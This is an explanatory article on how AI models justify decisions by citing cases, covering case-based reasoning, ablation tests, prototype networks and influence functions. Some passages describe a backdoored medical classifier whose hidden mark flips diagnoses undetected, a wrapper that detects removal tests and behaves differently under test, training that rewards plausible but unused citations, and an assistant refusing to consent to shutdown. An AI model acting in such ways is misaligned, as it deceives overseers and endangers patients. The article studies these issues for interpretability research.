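# Training AI models to justify decisions by citing the cases they relied on

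## What it means to cite a case and to have relied on it

A cited case is a training example, document or past decision that an AI model or tool presents as a basis for its output. For example, an image classifier may display a training photograph that resembles the picture it has just labelled, and a customer-service model may name an earlier ruling on a similar complaint. Researchers have built systems that work from past cases since the 1980s. Part of their appeal is that a person who sees the case can judge the decision. How much the case helps depends on whether the model used it to reach the decision, which the citation itself does not show.

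Suppose a customer asks for a refund on broken headphones 34 days after delivery, when the shop's limit is 30, and a model approves it. To justify the approval, the model could cite a training example, meaning one of the requests and answers it learned from. It could cite a document, such as the returns policy's paragraph on faulty goods, which a search step fetched and added to its input (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Or it could cite a past decision, such as a refund the shop gave last month for the same fault on day 33. A cited case with a recorded decision is called a precedent.

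An engineer can delete a document or a precedent from the input and rerun the model within seconds. Removing the effect of a training example is harder because the example changed the model's weights, so the engineer has to train the model again without it.

### Deciding by precedent

The most direct way to build a system that cites cases is to have it derive its decisions from them. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe a method that solves a new problem by finding a similar past one and reusing what worked. In their example, a physician is reminded of a patient from two weeks ago because the important symptoms match, and starts from that patient's diagnosis and treatment. They divide the process into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. For the headphones, the shop's system would retrieve the refund from day 33 and reuse its outcome by proposing approval.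 A supervisor might then revise the proposal, for example by deducting $10 for a missing cable, and the system would retain the corrected decision for future requests.

The nearest-neighbour classifier is a simpler relative of this method that finds the stored cases closest to the new one and takes a majority vote. Aamodt and Plaza would not call it typical case-based reasoning, since its cases are just lists of values and it never adapts an old solution. This simplicity is an advantage for studying citations. Suppose the shop records the days since delivery and the price for each request, and counts a difference of one day as much as a difference of $10. The straight-line distances from the new request (day 34, $80) are as follows.

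| Past case | Day | Price | Distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | $80 | 1 | approved |
| B | 36 | $80 | 2 | approved |
| C | 34 | $50 | 3 | refused |
| D | 37 | $120 | 5 | approved |
| E | 40 | $80 | 6 | refused |
| F | 42 | $140 | 10 | refused |

With five votes, cases A to E decide the result, and the classifier approves by three to two. A citation of those five cases is exact because no other case counted. Anyone can check this by removing A from the archive. F, a refusal, then moves into the top five, and the result becomes three to two against approval.

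Even this method doesn't show why a day should weigh as much as $10. In newer versions, a neural network determines this by turning each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the case, and cases with close embeddings count as similar. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that voting among embeddings is mathematically the same as voting under a learned measure of distance. The list of voters is still exact, but it leaves out the examples that trained the embedding, even though they helped determine which cases count as close.

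### Cases looked up afterwards

The shop then replaces the vote with a neural network trained on 50,000 old requests. Training adjusts the network's many internal numbers, called weights. It repeatedly computes a gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error, and changes the weights slightly to reduce that error. The trained network computes its answers from its weights, without looking up old cases. To keep providing citations, the shop leaves the old lookup running and prints the five nearest cases under the network's answer.

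The customer sees the same approval and the same five cases, A to E, but the network may have learned only to refund anything under $100. Under that rule, it would ignore the number of days and would have refused case D, which is listed as support. Deleting A from the archive now changes the printed list but not the answer, because the lookup isn't connected to the network's weights. The list may still be useful, but it is no longer evidence of how the network decided.

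Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, call such a pair a twin-system if the lookup is guided by some description of what the network learned. One way to get that description is to measure how much the prediction changes when an input feature is set to zero, averaged over the training set. Applied to the shop's network, this would show that only price matters, and the lookup would then rank E, a refusal, level with A and B. That list would be more faithful to the network, but Keane and Kenny still class it as justification after the fact, and they say its success depends on how closely the extracted weights match what the network computes.

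In one controlled test, similarity between a model's internal representations was a poor guide to where an answer came from. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns, so that it could have learned each fact only from the documents stating it. They then used several methods to rank the training documents for each answer. Comparing the model's final representations of question and document did badly at finding the true sources in every setting. Keyword matching did well, but the test favoured it because the made-up names appeared in both the questions and the documents. Yu and colleagues took representations only from the last word position of the last layer, so a different choice of embedding might do better.

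### Support and reliance

A citation can be supporting, faithful or both. A supporting citation names a source that backs the claim, whether or not the model used it. A faithful citation names something the output depended on. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) make nearly the same distinction, between corroborative and contributive attribution, and observe that two research fields had been using the word "attribution" for both. They think some jobs need both kinds. For example, a lawyer with a machine-written filing wants sources showing that it complies with local law, and also wants to know which training documents it borrowed from.

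Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give a simple example of a model citing a document that supports its answer but that it did not rely on. Someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin" from its training. It then finds a retrieved document that gives the same answer and cites it. The document supports the answer, but the answer would have been the same without it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, meaning that the model finds a source for an answer it already has. A reader cannot detect this, because a model that had taken its answer from the document would produce the same words and the same citation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) makes the same point and alters the model's internal components one by one to see which of them affect the citation.

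A model can also rely on a page that doesn't support its decision. If the search step fetches the returns policy for laptops, which allows 45 days, the model might apply it to the headphones and cite it. The citation is faithful, since the model would have refused without that page, but a laptop policy is a bad ground for a decision about headphones. Wallat and colleagues would not call the citation faithful, because their definition requires support as well as causal impact. Keeping the two separate is useful to reviewers, though, because a faithful citation shows them the cause of the error as soon as they open the page. If the model instead cites a page that supports its decision but that it didn't rely on, a lucky guess can look well-founded.

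### Testing reliance by removal

Since the text of an answer cannot settle whether the model relied on a source, researchers intervene. They remove something and run the model again, a procedure called ablation. The necessity test removes the cited case and asks whether the output changes. The sufficiency test removes everything else and asks whether the output survives. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave both a numerical form for text classifiers. Write *m(x)* for the probability that the model gives its original answer on the full input *x*, and *r* for the part it cites:

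- comprehensiveness (necessity) = *m(x)* − *m(x without r)*
- sufficiency = *m(x)* − *m(r alone)*

Suppose the shop's model reads five retrieved passages and puts the probability of approval at 0.90. The probability drops to 0.35 without the cited precedent and to 0.86 with the precedent alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.04. If the model relied on the precedent, the probability should fall a lot when the precedent is removed and hardly at all when only the precedent is kept, as it does here.

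Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both need a baseline. Removing any text can disturb a model, so DeYoung and colleagues also scored words chosen at random. On film reviews, removing random words gave a comprehensiveness of 0.058, against 0.187 for the words picked by their best-scoring method. A sufficiency test means little unless someone also tests the model with no sources. A model that knows the capital of Germany will answer "Berlin" when given only a page about Berlin's night-life, and would give the same answer if the page were blank.

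Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, report an example in which a model's citations did not match the measured influence of its documents. A small language model, given ten documents, correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and it cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. When Faizan and Alharthi removed the documents one at a time, one of the two cited documents scored below their threshold for influence, while seven uncited documents scored above it. This is limited evidence of a mismatch, because the score mostly measures how many words of the answer change. It averaged 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, so almost every removal counted as a near-total change, and the score can hardly distinguish used documents from unused ones.

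Redundancy is a deeper difficulty. The voting classifier might poll three cases instead of five, and the three closest might be near-identical approvals: $80 headphones returned on day 33 by three different customers. All the other nearby cases are refusals. The classifier approves by three votes to none. If any one of the three approvals is removed, a refusal takes its place, but approval still wins by two to one. The answer changes only if two or more are removed. Testing each case separately therefore suggests that none of the three is necessary, although the classifier relied on them and on nothing else. The sufficiency test does better, because any one of the three still produces an approval when it is the only case in the archive.

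Trained models show the same effect. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) reports that, in a small constructed dataset, removing one point from a cluster of similar points left the decision boundary where it was, and only a point with no neighbours of its kind received any credit. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) reports that copying every training example once reduced all the values from single removals to zero. As a remedy, both papers discuss averaging an example's effect over many different subsets of the data. Some of those subsets lack the example's duplicates, so its contribution shows. The credit is then divided, and each member of a large cluster receives a small share. Yu and colleagues found that redundancy also hurts methods that estimate a training example's effect from gradients. As they raised the number of documents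 stating each invented fact from 1 to 50, the share of true sources recovered fell from 0.70 to 0.45 for one such method and from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for another.

Ordinary documents repeat facts often enough for this to matter. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked questions about long reports and filings, and found that in about a fifth of them a needed fact also appeared outside the passage that the benchmark lists as evidence. They then tested four models with passages hidden. The models kept 76 to 94 percent of their previously correct answers when only the listed passage was hidden, but 20 to 53 percent when every known copy was hidden. The samples were small (25 to 32 answers per model), and the researchers had made sure that each input contained a copy, so the figures describe what happens when a needed fact is repeated.

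Hiding all the copies together makes the necessity test work again, but it now tests whether the answer depends on the fact. As Yuan and colleagues stress, it cannot show which copy the model read. This test may be enough for a shop that only wants to know whether its refunds follow precedent, but it will not be enough for a manager who needs to know whether one disputed ruling has been shaping later ones.

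### Who might game a citation, and who needs it

The model in training is one of the parties that gain from citations that look better than they are. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring process rates them, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. If the raters prefer answers whose sources look relevant, training will favour citing such sources, whether or not the model used them or intended to mislead.

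A supplier of documents has a plainer motive, since being cited brings readers and customers. Small changes to a document can make it more likely to be cited. In one experiment, *CITECHOICE* (2026) compared 113 documents in running prose with versions that broke the same words, in the same order, into a bulleted list. The list format raised the citation rate by 6.7 percentage points.

The operator of a system may want to look justified. In the five-case vote above, a shop could print A, B and D under its approval and leave out the two refusals. Every printed case would be real and would have counted, but the customer would not learn that the vote was close. If the system looks up cases after the decision, the operator has even more freedom to choose, because a large archive will contain a few supporting precedents for almost any outcome.

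Reporting removal scores next to each citation does not fully close these routes, because the scores can also be inflated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) targeted *ERASER*'s two measures by wrapping the classifier in a component that detects when someone has removed text and then changes the model's behaviour. On a set of medical trial reports, the comprehensiveness of words picked at random rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's score on the task stayed at 58.2. An auditor therefore needs some assurance that the model behaves the same way under test as it does in normal use.

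The overseer, such as the supervisor who signs off the shop's refunds, has the most to lose from a false citation. She cannot inspect millions of weights, but she can compare two requests for headphones and notice that the earlier customer had an extended warranty. If the precedent was a mistake, she can remove it from the archive before the mistake is repeated, but this corrects the model only if it relied on the case it cited. Worledge and colleagues argue that a source that merely confirms or contradicts a language model's answer does little to explain why the model gave it, and so offers little help in correcting the model.

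Cited cases may also encourage overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong, particularly if a user is too busy to open them. Rudin and colleagues warn that explanations attached to an opaque model can mislead people or give the model undeserved authority. They require an interpretable model only to let people decide whether to trust it, and they consider distrust a proper outcome. Faizan and Alharthi see the same danger in their own audit records, which users may take as proof that an answer is correct, so they recommend presenting influence scores as diagnostic signs rather than guarantees.

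## ProtoPNet, an image classifier that points to training images

The refund shop's printed cases stopped being evidence once the lookup ran separately from the network. A prototype network avoids this problem by comparing new images with past cases as part of its own calculation. Each prototype is a learned reference point that represents one training example or a group of similar ones. The network scores a new image by how close it is to the prototypes, so the examples it displays are ones it used in the calculation. Researchers developed the method on images, and language models such as PRISM and Steerling-8B now use related ideas.

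### From whole digits to parts of birds

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version for handwritten digits. The network compresses each image into an embedding of 40 numbers and measures its squared distance to 15 prototypes, which are also lists of 40 numbers. It takes a weighted sum of the 15 distances for each of the ten digits and turns the sums into probabilities. Training reduces classification errors and the error in reconstructing each image from its embedding. It also pulls every prototype towards some training image and every training image towards some prototype, which keeps the prototypes close to real digits. The network classified 99.22 percent of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.23 percent for an ordinary network of similar complexity.

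To display a prototype, Li and colleagues passed its 40 numbers through a decoder, a network that turns an embedding back into an image. The image resembles a training digit but is a reconstruction. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that such a decoder fails to produce realistic images when trained on natural photographs. The paper's design, ProtoPNet, doesn't need a decoder because each prototype is the embedding of a patch from a real training photograph. Using patches also lets the network compare a bird's head with one photograph and its wing with another.

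### How ProtoPNet scores a photograph

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet mainly on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, turns each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of embeddings, so that each embedding represents one patch. Each species has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 in total. The network measures the straight-line distance *d* between every patch and every prototype, and converts it into a similarity:

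similarity = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε))

Similarity increases as a patch gets closer to a prototype, and the small constant ε keeps it finite when the two coincide. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, which measures how strongly that part appears anywhere in the photograph. For each species, it then multiplies each of these highest similarities by a weight and adds up the results.

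Suppose a network has only three prototypes, and a photograph of a woodpecker gives the distances below, which are invented. The similarities are calculated with ε = 0.0001.

| Prototype | Smallest *d*² | Similarity | Weight for red-bellied | Weight for red-headed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of a red-bellied woodpecker | 0.01 | 4.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Wing of a red-bellied woodpecker | 0.05 | 3.0 | 1 | 0 |
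| Head of a red-headed woodpecker | 0.20 | 1.8 | 0 | 1 |

The red-bellied woodpecker scores 4.6 + 3.0 = 7.6 and the red-headed woodpecker scores 1.8. If these are the only two species, the final step converts the scores into a probability of 99.7 percent for red-bellied. The user sees the new photograph next to the training photograph, each with a box around the head, and a similar pair for the wing. In a real example from Chen and colleagues, a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to a head prototype and 4.392 to a wing prototype.

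The design lost little accuracy. Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and compared each version with the original network on cropped bird photographs. The change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 2.9 percentage points to a loss of 3.5. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 percent, though a user then has three times as many prototypes to look through.

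### Training and the projection step

Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns its embeddings and prototypes together by minimising

classification error + λ₁ × clustering + λ₂ × separation

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the extra terms count. For the clustering term, the network takes the patch in each training image that lies closest to any prototype of the correct species, and averages these squared distances over all images. For the separation term it does the same with prototypes of the wrong species and puts a minus sign in front. If a sparrow photograph has a patch at a squared distance of 0.3 from a sparrow prototype and one at 0.5 from a woodpecker prototype, it contributes 0.3 to clustering and −0.5 to separation. Minimising the sum therefore pulls sparrow patches towards sparrow prototypes and pushes them away from all others.

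At this point, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not exactly match the embedding of any real image patch. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest embedding among the patches of all training images of the same species. The network can then cite the photograph that patch came from.

Moving the prototypes could change the network's decisions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction will not change if the prototypes move only a short distance and the winning species leads by a wide enough margin. With ten prototypes per species, their formula requires a lead of at least about 14 points, but the woodpecker above led by less than 6. In practice, the clustering term does more to preserve predictions, because it keeps prototypes near real patches from the start.

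The third stage adjusts only the final weights. During the first stage, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for all others. The third stage pushes the negative weights towards zero, so the network relies less on reasoning like "this is a woodpecker because it doesn't look like a sparrow".

### What the sum guarantees

Because each score is a sum, anyone can calculate exactly what a prototype contributed. In the woodpecker example, the red-bellied woodpecker still scores higher without the head prototype (3.0 against 1.8) or without the wing prototype (4.6 against 1.8). It falls behind only if both are removed. The near-identical headphone refunds showed the same redundancy, but here it can be found without rerunning the model.

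The guarantee covers the prototype rather than the training photograph. If the photograph had never been in the training set, projection would have used the next-closest patch of the same species, and the decision might have been the same. The photograph also helped train the embeddings, as did thousands of others that the network never cites.

A display that shows only the strongest matches can also mislead. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with an invented network that distinguishes royal penguins from emperor penguins. One bird matches a "royal penguin beak" prototype with a similarity of 8, far above its other matches, and the network calls it a royal penguin by 115 points to 47. A second bird matches the same prototype equally strongly, but it also matches two emperor penguin prototypes with similarities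 of 6 and 7, so the network calls it an emperor penguin by 137 to 115. If the display shows only the top match, both birds get the same explanation even though the network classifies them differently.

Their remedy is to keep adding prototypes to the explanation until no image that fits it could receive a different label. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to later prototype networks, many of which compare embeddings by angle instead of distance. The drawback is that nobody knows beforehand how many prototypes an explanation will need.

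The sums in a trained ProtoPNet have more terms than these examples. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) reports that in a ProtoPNet trained on the bird photographs, 99.3 percent of the final weights were practically zero. With 2,000 prototypes, that leaves about 14 larger weights per species. There was roughly one negative weight for every four positive ones, so some of the evidence for a species was still the absence of something else. A person could check 14 terms, but a display of the top three or five would leave most of them out.

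The box drawn on the new photograph is less exact than the sum. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, point out that a patch's embedding can depend on pixels far outside the patch, because each layer mixes in information from neighbouring areas. They test this by changing only the pixels outside the box, in whatever way most weakens the match inside it. If the box contained all the evidence, the match would not change. According to figures in Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), *ProtoQuant*, the changes reduced the similarity of ProtoPNet's best match by 24 percent on average and lowered the model's accuracy from 76.4 to 68.2 percent. These are worst cases, and most of the similarity remained. Still, a user who sees a box around a bird's head cannot assume that the head alone produced the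 score.

### When the network and a person disagree about similarity

The formula doesn't require two patches with close embeddings to look alike to a person. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether patches the network matches can look different to people, and whether patches that look the same to people can stop matching for the network.

For the first test, Hoffmann and colleagues took photographs that the network classified correctly and added noise too faint for people to see. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head had matched the head in the photograph. After the change, it matched the bird's stomach with an even higher similarity, and the network still named the right species. They then tried to move the matches in 200 photographs, and succeeded for 99.5 percent with one network and 93.0 percent with another. They counted a photograph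 as a success if the match moved for any of its five strongest prototypes. Because they designed the noise to move the matches and had full access to the network, the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary photographs produce absurd matches.

Their second test involved no attacker. JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller, leaves faint traces that people rarely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if a collection came from two sources. When the test photographs had the same compression pattern, the networks classified 80 to 82 percent correctly. On the original, uncompressed photographs, accuracy fell to between 45 and 50 percent. In the examples they examined, similarity scores dropped sharply and different prototypes scored highest.

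The networks had evidently learned to use the compression traces, but the display would have shown a matching head or wing, with no sign that the file format was part of the match. This is a more serious problem for citations than the displaced head, because it can arise by accident and the explanation looks sensible. Hoffmann and colleagues worry most about medical images, where people are less likely to spot a bad match than with birds.

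They also tried two repairs. Training on deliberately disturbed images cut the success rate of the first attack to 34 and 27 percent, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8 to 56.3 percent for one network and from 79.6 to 58.8 percent for the other. Compressing training images at random, regardless of species, brought accuracy on uncompressed photographs back to between 76 and 78 percent and made the similarities more stable, though not completely. This second repair worked because the designers knew which irrelevant feature to randomise.

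### Bird classifiers with car prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek (2025) asked in *Birds look like cars* whether a network needs meaningful prototypes. They trained ProtoViT, a later relative of ProtoPNet built on vision transformers, to recognise the same 200 bird species. They then replaced its prototypes with patches from other images and trained it a little further. One set of replacements came from photographs of 13 bird species outside the original 200, and another from Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of 196 car models. The table gives the percentage of bird photographs that each version classified correctly.

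| Underlying network | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

The best network lost only 1.5 points with car prototypes. The DeiT-Small version recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because the bird's eye matched a car headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Other matches seemed to depend on colour, such as blue feathers matching blue paintwork.

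A prototype is a point in the embedding space, which helps explain the result. A car patch that happens to lie near the old prototype can replace it with little effect on the classifier's output, and further training can make up for some of the difference. The citation is still faithful in a narrow sense, because the car patch's embedding does enter the sum, but it gives a person no reason to believe that the bird is an auklet. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the prototypes are good grounds for a decision.

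Baniecki and Biecek draw a stronger conclusion, that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". In their view, these networks offer no firmer guarantee of correctness than opaque ones, and people who expect a match will tend to find one. For applications where security matters, they suggest using concept bottleneck models instead, which must first predict features that people have named and labelled. They add that nobody had yet tested those models against hidden triggers like those they planted in their second experiment.

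The car experiment does not show that an honestly trained network gives bad citations. ProtoPNet's projection step allows only patches from the correct species, and an auditor could check the complete list of prototypes against the training set. Anyone would notice a headlight, but a patch of feathers from the wrong species would be harder to spot. Replacing prototypes with such patches reduced accuracy about as little as replacing them with car patches did.

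In the second experiment, Baniecki and Biecek altered PIP-Net, another prototype network, so that adding a small mark to the corner of a medical image would reverse the diagnosis but leave the highlighted regions largely unchanged. In the strongest version for skin lesions, the mark changed 91.0 percent of predictions, while the alteration lowered accuracy on unmarked images only from 87.6 to 87.5 percent. An audit of the prototypes would not reveal the manipulation, because none of the images used to illustrate them contains the mark. The attack sometimes failed, and the display then highlighted the mark.

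### Comparisons and repairs

Later designs are meant to use fewer prototypes, or to make them more consistent or easier to recognise. Schlinge and colleagues compared three networks under the same conditions, using 22 measures and four image collections. The networks were ProtoPNet, ProtoPool, which lets species share prototypes, and PIP-Net, which learns to assign the same prototype to two altered versions of the same patch. PIP-Net was the most accurate on all four collections, scoring 74.0 percent on the birds against 70.2 for ProtoPNet and 67.3 for ProtoPool. It was also the simplest to follow, because only about 68 of its prototypes responded noticeably to a typical bird photograph, compared with 1,348 in ProtoPNet.

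None of the three reliably learned one prototype per body part. A prototype that seemed to represent a wing in one photograph often covered something else in another. Chen and colleagues had suggested deleting prototypes that respond to the background. When Schlinge and colleagues did this, ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds fell by about a point and much of the background remained. Their networks scored 5 to 10 percent lower than originally reported, partly because they used smaller embeddings, so better training might produce cleaner prototypes.

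PIP-Net has the best scores of the three designs, but it is the only one that doesn't compute with the examples it cites. It has no projection step, and Janusz and colleagues note that its prototypes may not correspond to any real training patch. The patches that a user sees are the closest examples found afterwards.

Janusz and colleagues' *ProtoQuant* leaves an existing image network unchanged and learns a fixed vocabulary of prototypes from its patch embeddings. Each prototype lies in the middle of a group of similar patches and represents the whole group. When the pixels outside the box changed, accuracy fell only from 87.9 to 86.2 percent in one version and from 85.2 to 84.9 in another. Both versions use newer underlying networks than the ProtoPNet in the comparison, which probably accounts for part of the gain. The box remained unreliable in the second version, where it moved almost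 as much as ProtoPNet's. To make the box more reliable, Sacha and colleagues add a training penalty that applies when hiding everything outside the highlighted region changes a match.

Designers can't tell from accuracy whether such repairs work. *OPAL* (2026) describes a network with one mechanism that keeps prototypes from becoming duplicates and another that ties each prototype to a single region. Without them, the network was just as accurate, but its prototypes were much less likely to stay on the same body part from one photograph to the next.

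Another repair, *Engram Memory Network* (2026), selects prototypes to suit each input so that the two look more alike. It reports that its prototypes resemble the input 17 percent more closely than those of the best competing method, averaged over five image collections. The comparison uses two automatic measures of visual similarity in place of human judgement. Neither measures how much a prototype contributed to the decision. A closer resemblance could also make a wrong answer more convincing, and only experiments with users can show whether it does.

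## Influence functions, which trace an output back to training examples

ProtoPNet's sum shows exactly what a prototype contributed to a decision, but not what difference the training photograph behind it made. An influence function is a formula that estimates this difference by approximating how a model's output would change if engineers removed one training example and retrained the model. The model needs no special design, so the refund shop could apply the formula to the network it has already trained on 50,000 old requests. The result is only an estimate, though, and for language models researchers must also approximate the formula itself.

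### From retraining to a formula

The necessity test for a training example is called leave-one-out retraining. If the shop's network takes an hour to train, testing all 50,000 requests would take almost six years. For a large language model, even retraining once may be too expensive.

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapted a shortcut from statistics to predict the effect of removing a training example. They calculated how the trained weights would shift if the example counted slightly more or less, and extrapolated from that.

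The calculation starts from the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over all *n* examples. Suppose one example, *z*, gets a small extra weight ε, so that training now minimises

average loss over all *n* examples + ε × (loss on *z*)

Nothing changes when ε is 0, but when ε is −1/*n*, the extra term cancels *z*'s share of the average, which amounts to removing *z*.

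At the lowest point, the gradient of this sum is zero, since otherwise a small change in the weights would reduce it further. A small ε upsets the balance by adding ε × *g(z)*, where *g(z)* is the gradient of the loss on *z*. The weights then move until the average loss produces an equal and opposite gradient. How far they move depends on the Hessian, a table that records how quickly the gradient changes as each weight changes. In plain words, it describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. In a steep valley, a small movement is enough to restore the balance, while in a shallow one the weights have to move further. With *H* for the Hessian,

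shift in weights ≈ −ε × *H*⁻¹ *g(z)*

Multiplying by *H*⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, is the equivalent of dividing by the curvature. Setting ε to −1/*n* gives the effect of removing *z*:

change in weights ≈ (1/*n*) × *H*⁻¹ *g(z)*

The last step goes from the weights to the output. Let *q* be a query, such as a new refund request together with the model's answer, and let *g(q)* be the gradient of the loss on it. Then

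change in loss on *q* ≈ (1/*n*) × *g(q)* · *H*⁻¹ *g(z)*

where the dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. If the change is positive, the model would do worse on the query without *z*, so *z* supported the answer. If it is negative, *z* worked against the answer.

A model with a single weight shows how close the approximation comes. The model estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss on each number is the squared distance from the estimate. The average loss is lowest when the estimate is 4. There, the gradient of the loss on 10 is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12. The Hessian is 2, because the gradient rises by 2 whenever the estimate rises by 1. Removing 10 should therefore change the estimate by ¼ × (−12 ÷ 2) = −1.5, which gives 2.5, while the true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

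The formula underestimates the change because it uses the curvature for all four numbers, although only three remain. For a mean, the predicted change is always (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true change, which is three quarters here. With 50,000 numbers, the error would be one part in 50,000.

Koh and Liang checked the formula on a simple classifier trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They took the 500 images with the largest predicted effects on one misclassified digit and retrained the classifier without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. They also found that similarity is a poor substitute for influence. In a classifier that separates 1s from 7s, many training images of a 7 made the model less sure that another 7 was a 7, but the formula without the Hessian scored every training 7 as helpful.

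### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. The small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has about 125 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 16 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang approximate *H*⁻¹ *g(q)* directly, in many small steps, without writing out the Hessian, and reuse the result for every training example. Even so, the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to before 2023 had 300 million weights.

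*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and estimates its curvature from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing the gradients at its output. It then corrects the estimate with another pass over the training data. K-FAC is the same method without this correction.

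In one example from Grosse and colleagues, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential passages all shared short phrases with this reply but had little to do with its meaning. One described an Israeli government with no right to "continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential passages included a scene from a novel in which a crew says goodbye to a computer called Hal, and a story about a man near death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues conclude that larger models generalise more abstractly. They also found that influence was spread over many passages rather than concentrated in a few.

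Accounting for curvature can change how training examples rank. Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 1 along the second. A query has the gradient (1, 1), training example A has (3, 0) and training example B has (0, 2). The dot product with the query's gradient is 3 for A and 2 for B, so A ranks first. Dividing each component by its curvature before taking the dot product gives 0.3 for A and 2 for B, so B ranks first.

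*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of handling the Hessian. Gradient similarity, or GradSim, leaves it out and compares the gradients directly. TrackStar replaces it with a table of how the gradients vary together, and gives less weight to directions that dominate the queries. K-FAC comes closest to the true Hessian. In all three, the researchers compress each gradient into a shorter list of numbers so that they can store one for every training sentence. They also scale the gradients to the same magnitude so that unusually large ones don't dominate.

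### A test with known sources

Sindlinger and colleagues controlled the training data so that they would know the true sources of an output in advance. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and removed the sentences that contained it. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on what remained. If only the first model got a question right, the removed sentences were probably the reason, and a good influence score should rank them near the top.

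The models used GPT-2's design and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. Each grammar question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and a model passed if it gave the correct one a higher probability. The researchers sampled five million training sentences and, for each, subtracted its influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one. The table shows the percentage of the ten highest-ranked training sentences that had the property, for the model with the most training data.

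| Example of the property | Questions | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (not "all cars") | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 | below K-FAC |
| "I'm not playing anymore" (not "I'm playing anymore") | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 | below K-FAC |
| "Which girls ran?" (not "Which ran girls?") | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 | level with K-FAC |
| "The boy hurt himself" (not "herself") | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 | 100 |

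K-FAC did best on all four. EK-FAC's extra correction made almost no difference. In a comparison on fewer sentences, EK-FAC averaged 56.1 percent and K-FAC averaged 55.9 percent.

The results for facts were weaker. A fact linked two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, and a training sentence counted as a hit only if it contained both. At most 35 percent of the top ten sentences were hits for Common Corpus, and at most 26 percent for a separate model trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar scored highest, and K-FAC was close behind. Both figures are still far above chance, because the sentences filtered out for all the facts together made up only 0.61 percent of one corpus and 1.20 percent of the other.

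BM25 is a standard keyword-search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. It scored perfectly on "himself", as expected, since the researchers had found those sentences by searching for such words. For facts, the subtraction put BM25 at a disadvantage, because comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves it searching only for "France". Its results improved substantially when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work in which BM25 beat TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact.

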